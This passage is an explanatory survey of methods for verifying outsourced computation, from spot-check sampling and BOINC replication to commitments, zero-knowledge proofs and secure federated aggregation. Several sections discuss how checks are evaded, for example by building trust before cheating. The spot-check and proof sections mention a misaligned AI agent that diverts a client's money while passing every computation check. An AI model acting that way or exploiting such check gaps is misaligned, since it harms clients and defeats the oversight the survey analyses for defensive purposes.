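If 1 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 components are bad, 300 random checks will find at least one bad component about 95 per cent of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 checks would do about as well among ten million components if 1 per cent of them were bad.

If only one of the 10,000 components is bad, an operator who checks 300 has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the operator would have to check 9,500.

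Sampling measures common faults well. If 300 checks find three bad components, the true share is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. If they find none, it is probably below 1 per cent. But a share below 1 per cent could still mean dozens of bad components, and the sample doesn't show how much damage each could do. It will almost certainly miss a single agent that empties a client's account, even though it will detect a fault shared by a hundred slightly slow chips.

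Repeating the sample helps if the fault persists. An operator that checks a different 300 components each day covers the whole fleet in about 33 days, so it will find the single bad one after about 17 days on average. That is fast enough for a defective chip, but not for an agent that does its damage in an afternoon. For rare and severe faults, it makes more sense to choose what to check by risk, for example by checking every large payment and 1 per cent of the small ones.

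Real checks also miss some bad components. If each check detects a bad component only half the time, the 95 per cent in the first example falls to 78 per cent.

### When the threat of a check deters cheating

Spot checks can also prevent faults if the component's owner fears them. Suppose the owner of a rented machine gains g by cheating undetected and loses L if a check exposes the fraud, which happens with probability q. On average, cheating then earns (1 − q)g − qL. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

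q > g/(g + L).

If running a smaller model saves the owner $1 on a job and failing a check forfeits a $99 deposit, any chance of detection above 1 per cent makes cheating unprofitable. With a $1 deposit, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. With no deposit, cheating is profitable unless detection is certain.

L, the loss to a cheat who is caught, is close to zero when accounts are easy to replace. The operator can raise L by asking for a deposit. It can also check all of a newcomer's work for a while, so that a cheat who opens a new account has to do a period of honest work again.

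AI agents are harder to deter with penalties. An agent has no deposit to lose, and whether it would count being switched off as a loss depends on what it is pursuing, which its operator may not know. Penalties can push the firm that supplies the agent to supervise it better, since the firm may have money and contracts to lose, but they may not affect the agent itself. A worn chip cannot be deterred at all. When a component cannot be deterred, the operator can rely only on the chance of catching a fault before it does serious harm.

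### Why checks must be unpredictable

A provider that knows which jobs the customer will check can do those honestly and cheat on the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who audit a cloud provider's training runs. If the customer starts auditing while training is still running, the provider can observe the checks and estimate how often they happen and which parts they cover. It is safest to choose what to check only after the provider has handed over a fixed record of all the work.

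The checkers may need checking too, because when nearly all the work is done honestly, a checker can approve everything without looking and almost always be right. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a design for networks in which strangers rent out machines to run language models, has the same machines produce answers and check them. Both kinds of job arrive in the same format, so a machine can't tell which it is doing. A checker must also submit a few randomly chosen numbers from the middle of the calculation, which it can't easily supply without doing the work.

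### Volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people let research projects run calculations on their home computers and phones, so the projects rely on large numbers of unknown and unreliable machines. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software that most of these projects use, which ran on about 700,000 active devices at the time.

In BOINC's basic method, the server sends each job to two unrelated computers. If the results agree, it accepts them. Otherwise it sends the job to a third computer, and keeps sending it to more until enough results match or it reaches a limit. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) reports that this astronomy project at first ran three copies of each job and later two, always on machines with different owners.

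Two computers can run the same job correctly and return slightly different results because they round differently. For many calculations, a project can accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. But in physical simulations, tiny differences often grow until the results are very different. For these jobs, BOINC can send all copies to computers of the same type, which give identical results.

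Volunteers earn credit for accepted results, which gives some of them a reason to fake the work. If a job asks whether a large number is prime, the answer is usually no, so a cheat who always answers no will usually match the honest result. Anderson proposes that the program also return intermediate values from the calculation, which a cheat cannot guess.

Doing every job twice wastes at least half the computing power. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. It keeps separate counts for different versions of a program, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but unreliable on its graphics chip. Adaptive replication lowers the average to little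 more than one run per job.

Anderson states that this keeps accepted errors rare even with malicious volunteers. A malicious volunteer can still do some harm by returning honest results until the server trusts their computer, then faking them. If the server duplicates one in a hundred of the trusted computer's jobs, a computer that fakes every result gets about 99 false results accepted, on average, before one is caught.

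### Credibility scores

Luis Sarmenta proposed in the early 2000s that a server assigning jobs to workers should calculate how likely each result is to be right. The server occasionally sends a worker a job with a known answer, and it bans any worker that gets one wrong. A worker's credibility is the probability that its next result is right, given how many of these tests it has passed.

Suppose a share f of workers is dishonest and each of them falsifies a result with probability s. A dishonest worker passes k tests with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. One that falsifies often is unlikely to last that long, and one that falsifies rarely does little harm. The most damaging rate lies in between, at s = 1/(k + 1). Even at that rate, the chance that the next result from a worker with k passed tests is wrong stays below

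f/(1 − f) × 1/(ke), where e ≈ 2.718.

If a tenth of the workers are dishonest, a worker that has passed 20 tests gives a wrong result at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Its credibility is therefore at least 99.8 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for a new worker.

The server then repeats each job until the combined credibility of the matching results reaches a target, say 99 per cent. One result from the tested worker is enough. If new workers are each right with probability 0.9, two matching results from them are right with probability 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 98.8 per cent, even if all wrong answers match each other. The server needs a third matching result, which raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. A fixed rule of two copies would repeat the tested worker's jobs unnecessarily and fall just short of the target for new workers.

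The calculation assumes that dishonest workers falsify at a steady rate, cannot recognise the tests and cannot return under a new name after a ban. It does not cover a worker that passes 20 tests and then starts falsifying everything.

### Commit first, sample afterwards

Volunteer computing jobs are small enough to repeat in full, but training a language model is too large for that, so a checker has to pick out small pieces of the calculation. To prevent it from altering those pieces once it knows which they are, the provider must first send a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the data.

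A common way to make one is to build a Merkle tree. The provider hashes every piece of its record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It sends only this final hash to the checker. To reveal one of a million pieces later, the provider sends that piece and 20 hashes. The checker uses them to recompute the final hash and compares the result with the one it already holds.

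Jin and colleagues use commitments to check fine-tuning when the provider keeps the model secret. Their system, AFTUNE, divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The provider records the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. A protected area of the provider's own processor recomputes them, and the customer learns only whether they were computed correctly.

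If every block is correct and its inputs match its neighbours' outputs, the whole training run is correct. Local checks establish a global property here, as they do with the labels on a spanning tree. A provider that cheats must leave at least one bad block, but possibly only one.

The results follow the sampling formula closely. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, checking ten blocks at random exposes the provider about 65 per cent of the time. For a model with eight billion parameters, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would, 99.3 per cent of the time, catch a provider that skipped half the training steps. But if the provider changed a tenth of the parameters at a single step, there might be only one bad block, and checking half the blocks would find it half the time.

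A customer worried about a particular attack can improve the odds of catching it by concentrating checks on the blocks it would affect. In one published attack, 1,401 harmful training examples would affect at least 22 blocks, all at the model's input. Checking a tenth of the input blocks would find at least one bad block 90 per cent of the time. In a model eight blocks deep, spreading the same number of checks evenly across all the model's blocks would find one only about 24 per cent of the time.

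For a model with 14 billion parameters, keeping the records slowed training by 11 to 28 per cent, depending on the size of the blocks. Larger blocks need fewer records, but each block takes longer to check. Each check took between half a minute and two minutes.

### Certifying a whole training run

Researchers may want to prove to anyone, not only to a customer, that they trained a model on the data they name. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) run a program alongside training that records each update in a signed chain of hashes and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. With the program running, training a two-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

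A trainer could try to swap in different parameters between two recorded updates. To prevent this, the program multiplies each of the model's matrices by a fixed random matrix after every update and stores a hash of the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few parameters would almost certainly change the hash.

Replaying 1 per cent of updates gives a 1 per cent chance of catching a single false update and a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates. In tests, the method almost always detected when training data had been added, removed or replaced at rates that earlier studies found harmful.

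The method's weak point is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. The fast version disguises the program's code to stop the trainer from altering or imitating it. Liu and Sharma treat it as an engineering assumption that this disguise will hold, but a determined trainer with full control of the machines has time to look for a way around it.

### Following one path through a model

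Commitments can also let a customer check a single answer with very little computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value that the model computes to produce an answer. The customer picks one output value at random, asks for the values that fed into it and checks the arithmetic with the model's committed weights. The customer then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check, working back until they reach the input.

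Following a whole path works better than checking one random value in the model. Similar models compute nearly the same values in early layers and differ mainly in later ones, so an early value may look right even if the provider used the wrong model. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the customer's input, which the provider cannot change.

For a language model with seven billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same computer, a full cryptographic proof of the same kind of calculation took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long. The path method sends more data than the full proof (about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes) and reveals some of the model's weights.

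It also gives a weaker guarantee, because its security rests on experiments, not on a proof that covers every possible cheat. The method is meant to detect a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour. Attempts to construct false intermediate values for the language model always failed by a wide margin. But the experiments compared only one pair of language models, on 25 short texts, so a cleverer forgery or a closer imitation may still succeed.

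### Settling a dispute between two providers

In refereed delegation, a customer pays two providers to run the same calculation and needs only one of them to be honest. Both providers commit to the state after each step. If their answers agree, the customer accepts them.

If the two providers disagree, the customer looks for the first step where their results differ. Suppose the calculation has eight steps. The customer compares the states after step 4, which match, then after step 6, which differ, and then after step 5, which match, so the dispute is about step 6. The customer runs that step itself, starting from the state both providers accept, and sees which of them is lying. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so a calculation with a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. Anchuri and colleagues give a version for neural networks.

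The customer needs only one of the two providers to be honest, whereas Byzantine agreement needs two thirds of the participants to be. One is enough because the customer can check the disputed step itself instead of relying on a vote.

The method at least doubles the computation needed for every answer, and it fails if both providers return the same wrong result, because then no dispute arises. Like ByteDance's comparison of training replicas, it also requires honestly computed results to match to the last bit. Otherwise the search will find a harmless rounding difference, and one of the providers will be blamed for it.

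### Checking a text faster than writing it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A checker already has the finished text, so it can run the model on the whole text at once, which uses the chips far more efficiently. It then compares its intermediate values with those the provider committed to, and a match confirms that the right model processed the text. Because the checker takes the text as given, it doesn't have to reproduce the random choices made in writing it. Checking that the provider also chose the words as agreed would require more information, such as a recorded random seed.

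Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Gradient, estimate that such a check takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to produce the original answer. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and answer. It gives 1 per cent only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt, so the estimate suits long answers to short questions. If a model reads a long report and answers with a single word, checking the answer takes about as much computation as producing it.

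In this system, small groups of randomly chosen checkers vote on each answer. If 30 per cent of all checkers are dishonest, a group of five has a dishonest majority about 16 per cent of the time, so a losing party can appeal once to a new group. Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that the possibility of an appeal is enough to make honest voting the best strategy for everyone, as long as most checkers in the whole network are honest.

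### Trusted hardware

Another approach is to run the work on a chip that even the provider can't tamper with. Such a chip has a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that shields a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, which a distant customer can verify. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker and design, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, for instance by timing their operations.

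Running everything inside this protected area is often too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the most recent GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support it. Older ones such as the A100 do not support it at all, and the H100 loses much of its speed when it encrypts data going in and out. Many ordinary processors have a protected area, but training a language model entirely in one took eight to nine times as long as training on an unprotected GPU.

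One proposed method divides training between a protected processor and ordinary GPUs. For example, a company may have promised to add random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. Noise makes the model worse, so the company has a reason to leave it out. The protected processor therefore stores the model and adds the noise itself, while the GPUs compute the gradients. The processor recomputes a random selection of these gradients to check them. This slowed the training of language models by only 4.4 to 14.9 per cent.

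Sampling catches frequent cheating but misses rare cheating, so Ge and colleagues measured how much a company could gain from the rare kind. Falsifying 50 training steps, less than 1 per cent of each language model's total, improved the model's scores by less than one point. The largest gain on any task was about 2.3 points, for a small model trained on shopping data. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps, the processor would have to check about 6 per cent of all steps.

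The result is reassuring about a company that wants a better model, but it does not cover one that wants to expose a particular person. Ge and colleagues calculate that if all the false steps targeted the same person, the measure of that person's privacy loss could in theory grow several hundredfold. They did not test such an attack, which would be rare but severe.

### How much disagreement to allow

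A checker that recomputes work on different hardware has to allow for rounding differences. If the tolerance is too small, honest providers fail the check, and if it is too large, dishonest providers can alter the work and still pass.

Jin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. When a model calculated in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the rounding differences were about as large as the smallest changes that could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With 32-bit numbers, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which left no useful room for cheating in their tests. They therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers. For training, bfloat16 was precise enough, because a harmful change to the parameters had to be far larger than the rounding differences.

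Many small changes could still add up over a long training run. Ge and colleagues keep a running total of the differences they find in checked steps and stop the training when the total exceeds a limit. A provider can then hide a small change in a few steps but not in every step. If the difference in one step is unusually large, the protected processor recomputes the step with 64-bit numbers to check whether rounding can explain it.

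### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to sample. The provider attaches a short cryptographic proof that the whole calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it in seconds or less without seeing the model or any private data. These proofs rest on mathematical assumptions, so the checker does not have to trust a chip maker or count on another provider being honest.

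Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which confirms a huge sum without adding it up. In a small example, f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and the provider claims that the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The provider sends the formula 5x + 3, claiming that it equals f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. It then picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23.
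2. The provider sends 7y + 8 and claims that this equals f(4, y). The checker confirms that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks a random y, say 5, which gives 43.
3. The checker computes f(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 for itself, and accepts.

A provider that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value, here 27 instead of 23. The provider then has to justify that wrong value in the next step, and the checker's own calculation exposes it at the end. Each round removes one variable, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the method suits neural networks. Like Freivalds' test, it relies on random numbers that the provider cannot know in advance.

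Producing the proof is the expensive part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the published systems. Proving that a model with 13 billion parameters correctly processed a text of 2,048 tokens takes a little over 13 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the proofs for 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days. (One company claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but this figure comes from its own blog and has not been through peer review.)

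Proofs take so many computing resources partly because they have to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. A single GPU can handle this only because the system works through the layers one by one. Proofs also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, which AI chips are poorly suited to. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole numbers or numbers with a fixed count of digits, so the proof applies to the converted model, not the floating-point original.

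Some proofs about training show that every update followed the agreed procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead describes a proof that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed score on a given set of texts. This proof takes the same amount of work however long the training took, but it doesn't show how the provider arrived at those weights. In federated learning, similar proofs can show that a phone's hidden update stays within agreed limits.

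### Choosing a method

The reported costs come from different models, machines and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Reported cost | What the customer has to trust | What a passed check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate jobs (Anderson) | At least double, close to single with adaptive replication | Unrelated volunteers do not collude | Two machines got the same result |
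| Refereed dispute (Anchuri and colleagues) | At least double | One of two providers is honest | The result is correct |
| Sampled blocks (Jin and colleagues) | 11 to 28 per cent more training time for a 14-billion-parameter model | The protected processor | The sampled blocks are correct |
| Replayed updates (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19 per cent more training time | The recording program | The sampled updates are correct |
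| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Experiments on how models differ | The provider probably did not use a very different model |
| Rerun text (Wang and colleagues) | About 1 per cent for long answers | Most checkers are honest | The right model processed the text |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the work for fine-tuning | Cryptographic assumptions | Every step covered by the proof is correct |

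For most commercial work, sampling from committed records looks like the best tradeoff today, because a provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often to save much, which a sample is likely to catch. Full proofs make sense for small or especially important calculations, where a single false step could matter. A customer could also combine the two by having the provider commit to all its answers and asking for full proofs of only a few.

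### A correct calculation can give a wrong answer

All these methods compare what a provider did with what it said it would do. A proof can show that the bank's agreed model read a client's file and returned "reject", but not that the file was accurate or the rejection fair. If the training data contained a hidden flaw from the start, the model will have it too, and a proof that training followed the agreed procedure will still be valid.

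Some answers depend on facts that no computer can calculate, such as a doctor's judgement or the result of a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız explain in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that no general method can verify such answers much faster than repeating the whole task. Researchers make faster checks possible by adding assumptions. One is that when two AI systems debate the answer in front of a judge, at least one of them is honest. Another is that a few wrong judgements or measurements would not change the final answer, so the judge needs to check only some of them.

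Chiesa and colleagues prove that keeping the data secret makes verification harder, even for a checker with plenty of time. Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every test in a series. If the checker doesn't order any laboratory tests of the molecule, a company that made up the results could send exactly the same messages as an honest one. If the checker does order tests, it has to give the laboratory the molecule and so learns the secret. The proof treats the test results as random, so verification that keeps the data secret may still be possible for some particular tasks.

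Their solution is for the doctor or laboratory to sign each answer. The company can then prove that it holds signed results for a molecule that passed, without revealing the molecule, but the proof is reliable only if the signer is.

For an AI agent, the consequences of an action matter more than the calculation behind it. If a misaligned agent decides to send a client's money to a stranger, its model may still have computed that decision correctly. Every spot check of the computation would then pass, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the agreed model made the decision.

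## How can contributions be combined when nobody may see them singly?

In federated learning, a phone can run the agreed training program correctly and still do harm by running it on made-up data. The server therefore needs to combine the phones' contributions in a way that limits the harm any one phone can do. This is fairly easy if the server can examine each contribution, and much harder if the contributions must stay private.

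Engineers call each phone a client and its adjustment an update, which lists how far to move each of the model's parameters.

### Robust rules for visible updates

Suppose ten clients send updates for a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 1 and a bad one sends 100. The usual method is to take the mean, which here is (9 × 1 + 100)/10 = 10.9, far from what the honest clients sent. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 1, and would still be 1 if the bad client had sent a million.

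The median is a simple example of robust aggregation, which combines contributions so that a limited share of bad ones can change the result by only a limited amount. Real updates contain thousands or billions of numbers, and three rules for combining them are common.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for each parameter. It tolerates bad clients as long as they make up fewer than half of the total, because the middle value then always lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

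The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest, so it tolerates up to k bad clients, where k must be less than half the number of clients. In the example above, trimming with k = 1 leaves eight values of 1.

Krum compares whole updates. If there are n clients and at most f are bad, it scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, then uses only the update with the lowest score. For example, suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9, with f = 1. Each score then covers the two closest values. The score of 1.1 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the lowest, while the score of 9 is about 119. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so among 100 clients it tolerates up to 48 bad ones. As the number rises beyond that, the bad clients could eventually send updates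 so close together that Krum selects one of them.

For 1,000 clients, Krum must compute almost 500,000 distances between complete updates. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports that the median and trimmed mean require less computation and come close to the best statistically possible accuracy with bad clients. All three rules tolerate more bad members than Byzantine agreement does, because a single trusted server receives every update, so no client can send different versions to different recipients.

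### Unusual or harmful?

These rules work best when honest clients send nearly the same update. But people's data differ, and an honest client with unusual data can look just like a harmful one.

Suppose at most two of ten clients are bad, and the server receives eight values of 0 and two of 10. If the two clients that sent 10 are bad, the honest average is 0. But those two may be honest clients whose owners write in another language, and two of the eight that sent 0 may be bad. The honest values are then six 0s and two 10s, which average 2.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes of the honest average will be off by at least 1.25 in one of them.

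No rule that looks only at the updates can avoid this error, and adding more clients in the same proportions does not reduce it. If a share ε of the clients may be bad and an equally large group of honest clients may differ from the rest by d, the same argument gives a minimum error of

εd ÷ (2(1 − ε)).

The error can reach zero only if there are no bad clients or the honest ones agree.

The median of the ten numbers is 0, so the model would learn nothing from the two unusual clients even if they were honest. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some robust methods perform well when clients have similar data and worse when they do not. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) began with 100 clients that all had images of handwritten digits, and later switched some of them to photographs of house numbers. Filters that set their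 limit on update size using handwritten digits rejected every update from the clients with photographs, though all of those clients were honest.

Bad clients can also get past such filters by coordinating small deviations.

### Adding up hidden updates

Filters of this kind need access to each update, but Choi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct a client's training data from its update. Secure aggregation prevents these attacks by revealing only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues introduced it for federated learning in 2017, using random masks that cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

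Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which they can do through the server without the server learning it. One client in the pair adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it. The numbers are 20 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 14 for B and C. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so −39 becomes 61.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
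|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 31 | 56 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 14 | 1 |
| C | 6 | − 31 − 14 | 61 |

The messages add up to 118. Dropping the first digit leaves 18, which is the sum of the three updates. Each message by itself looks like a random number between 0 and 99.

If C's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the other two messages add up to 57. The true sum of A's and B's updates is 12, and the extra 45 comes from masks that C's message would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each client splits the key behind its masks into shares and gives them to other clients. A set number of shares is enough to reconstruct the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The server collects the shares of C's key, works out the masks 31 and 14, and subtracts them.

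This creates a new risk if C was only slow. Once the server knows C's masks, a late message of 61 reveals C's update, because 61 + 45 = 106, which wraps around to 6. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, describe the usual solution. Each client adds an extra mask known only to itself and splits the seed for this mask into shares too. The server then requests shares of the seed for each client whose message arrived, and shares of the key for each missing client. The other clients must never give the server both kinds of share for the same client.

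If every client exchanges masks with every other, 1,000 clients form almost 500,000 pairs. In newer versions, each client exchanges masks with a fixed number of neighbours. With 40 neighbours each, 1,000 clients form 20,000 pairs.

The privacy depends on who colludes with the server. If A and B told the server their updates, it could subtract them from 18 and learn C's. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) points out that a server may also learn something by comparing rounds. If the sum is 18 with C and 12 without, and A's and B's updates have barely changed, C's update must be about 6. The server therefore has to choose the clients for each round carefully.

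### Why privacy and robustness conflict

The server cannot learn anything about the updates from the median of the masked messages 56, 1 and 61, or from the distances between those messages. In the first example, it would learn only that ten updates add up to 109, and it would get the same sum if ten honest clients each sent 10.9.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) explains that robust rules need the individual updates, or statistics about them, while secure aggregation hides both. Many designs therefore provide either robustness or privacy and assume the other is unnecessary. Rajabi and Toorani, for example, state that their system does not protect against malicious clients.

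Researchers have tried three ways around the conflict. A client can prove a property of its hidden update, a group of computers can test the update without seeing it, or the server can apply a robust rule to encrypted updates.

### Proving that an update is not too large

The simplest useful property to prove about an update is its size. The L2 norm is the update's geometric length, so the update (3, 4) has an L2 norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ norm is its largest entry regardless of sign, here 4. Limiting an update's size limits its influence. If no client in the first example may send a value above 2, the bad client can raise the mean only from 1 to 1.1.

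Armadillo is a secure aggregation system in which each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within both kinds of limit. The proof relies on the fact that every whole number from 0 upwards is the sum of four squares, while a negative number never is. To prove that (3, 4) is no longer than 6, the client computes 6² − 5² = 11 and finds four squares that add up to it, such as 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. It then proves that the hidden update and the four hidden numbers satisfy the equation

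6² = 3² + 4² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0².

For the update (6, 3), the difference would be 36 − 45 = −9, and no four squares add up to a negative number. Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around like the two-digit sums above, which could make −9 look like a large positive number. The client therefore also proves that the hidden numbers are too small for this to happen.

Armadillo hides updates with encryption instead of pairwise masks. Each client encrypts its update with a key much shorter than the update and sends shares of the key to a committee of several hundred other clients. The encrypted updates can be added together, and the sum of the keys decrypts the total. The committee gives the server only the sum of the keys. If a client drops out before sending its update, the server leaves it out, since there are no masks to cancel.

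A bad client might send valid shares to some committee members and invalid ones to others, so that the members add up keys from different sets of clients. A member that receives an invalid share can prove this to the server, which then removes the client for everyone. Some earlier systems had to abandon the round when they detected a cheating client.

Armadillo needs three rounds of messages, while the closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13. Each round adds delay because the server has to wait for slow phones. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. A client needed 1.1 seconds of computation for an update of about 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000, and it sent between 166 and 660 kilobytes. These times come from an Apple M4 chip, so an older phone would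 probably take longer.

The server has to follow the procedure, but it may try to learn individual updates and may collude with some clients. The main settings assume at most 5 per cent of clients are corrupt, and the simulations go up to 10 per cent with a larger committee. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and exclude large language models. A model with eight billion parameters has about 500,000 times as many numbers as the largest update they tested.

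They describe norm limits as a practical first line of defence that more sophisticated attacks can evade. One study they cite set the limit so that 90 per cent of honest updates would stay within it, and this nearly stopped attacks that rely on enlarging updates. But the tenth of honest updates that exceed such a limit are likely to come from the clients with the most unusual data.

### Testing updates without seeing them

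SLVR tests whether an update improves the model. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from inputs that none of them can read. A client could split the number 6 into the shares 41, 83 and 82 and send one to each of three computers. The shares add up to 206, and keeping only the last two digits gives 6. The computers can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, and can multiply or sort them by exchanging messages. They can therefore compute a median, which no one could compute from masked updates.

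Each client provides its update and a small sample of its data, both in this hidden form. If up to 10 of 100 clients may be bad, the computers test each updated model on data from 21 randomly chosen clients, so most of the 21 must be honest. Each test measures how much the update raises or lowers the model's accuracy. For each update, the computers drop the five highest and five lowest results and average the other 11. They keep the 90 updates with the best averages. They also discard updates much larger than the median size.

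Choi and colleagues tested SLVR on a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, with 10 per cent of the clients bad. Against simple attacks, SLVR did no better than checks of an update's size or direction, and all the methods ended with 77 to 80 per cent accuracy. Against attacks designed for each defence, SLVR reached 73 per cent, while the other methods fell to between 12 and 29 per cent. This was a demanding test, because the attackers could directly set the test results from bad clients' data. With 20 per cent bad clients, SLVR's accuracy was still 72 per cent after 1,000 rounds. The comparison did not include the median, trimmed mean or Krum.

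SLVR also learned from clients with house-number photographs, whose updates other filters had rejected. But Choi and colleagues had switched off its size check for that test, so the complete system might reject some of those updates too.

More than half of the computers have to be honest. The version that was timed also assumes that the dishonest ones follow the procedure and only try to learn secrets. Over a simulated long-distance network, testing and selecting updates from ten clients took a little over two minutes for a small image model. For a larger model and 20 clients, it took 58 minutes over that network and seven minutes over a fast local one. At 58 minutes per round, the 500 rounds of the accuracy test would take 20 days. That test had 100 clients, so it would probably take longer unless the operator used many more machines in parallel.

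### Robust rules on encrypted updates

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to run a robust rule. *PRoVeFL* (2026) argues that this encryption can support both robustness and checks on the server, whereas many systems that combine secure aggregation with robustness only limit the size of updates. The difficulty is how much computation the encryption requires.

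Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, avoid most of it by having each client apply the rule to its own update. They use a rule called FLTrust, in which a server trains on a small trusted dataset to produce a reference update. A client's weight depends on the angle θ between its update and this reference:

weight = max(0, cos θ).

FLTrust gives an update a weight of 1 if it points in the same direction as the reference, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees away, and 0 if it is 90 degrees or more away. It also scales all updates to the length of the reference, so a client can't gain influence by sending a longer one.

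Each client computes its weight, multiplies its update by that weight and encrypts the result. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it did all this correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. Because it only needs to add them, a much faster kind of encryption that supports addition is enough. A second server holds the decryption key and sees only the total. If the two servers worked together, they could decrypt every client's contribution.

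For a model with 19,000 parameters, a round of ByzSFL took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version with fully homomorphic encryption. ByzSFL was therefore about 85 times faster, not about 100 times as stated in the paper's summary. Rounds take longer and involve more data as the model and the number of clients grow. With 304,000 parameters and only two clients, a round took 166 seconds and each client sent 128 megabytes.

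Fan and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, although they report that FLTrust can withstand more than 90 per cent bad clients. They measured time and data traffic but not accuracy under attack, so the 90 per cent figure is untested for ByzSFL. The method also depends on the trusted dataset. If the data leave out an unusual group of honest clients, the reference may point away from their updates, which would then receive little or no weight.

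| System | What it checks | Whom the operator must trust | Bad clients | Measured time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo (Ma and colleagues) | Size of the update | One server that follows the procedure | 5 per cent, up to 10 in simulations | 37 to 55 seconds for 1,000 clients and up to 16,000 parameters |
| SLVR (Choi and colleagues) | Size, and accuracy on other clients' data | More than half of the computers | 10 to 20 per cent in tests | 2 to 58 minutes for 10 to 20 clients on a slow network |
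| ByzSFL (Fan and colleagues) | Weight computed from a trusted reference | Two servers that do not collude | A minority, not tested under attack | 38 seconds for 19,000 parameters |

Armadillo is the most practical of the three for large numbers of phones, but its check is the weakest. SLVR has the best evidence that it withstands strong attacks. It would suit a few hospitals or banks with fast connections better than a million phones.

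### Checking the server's sum

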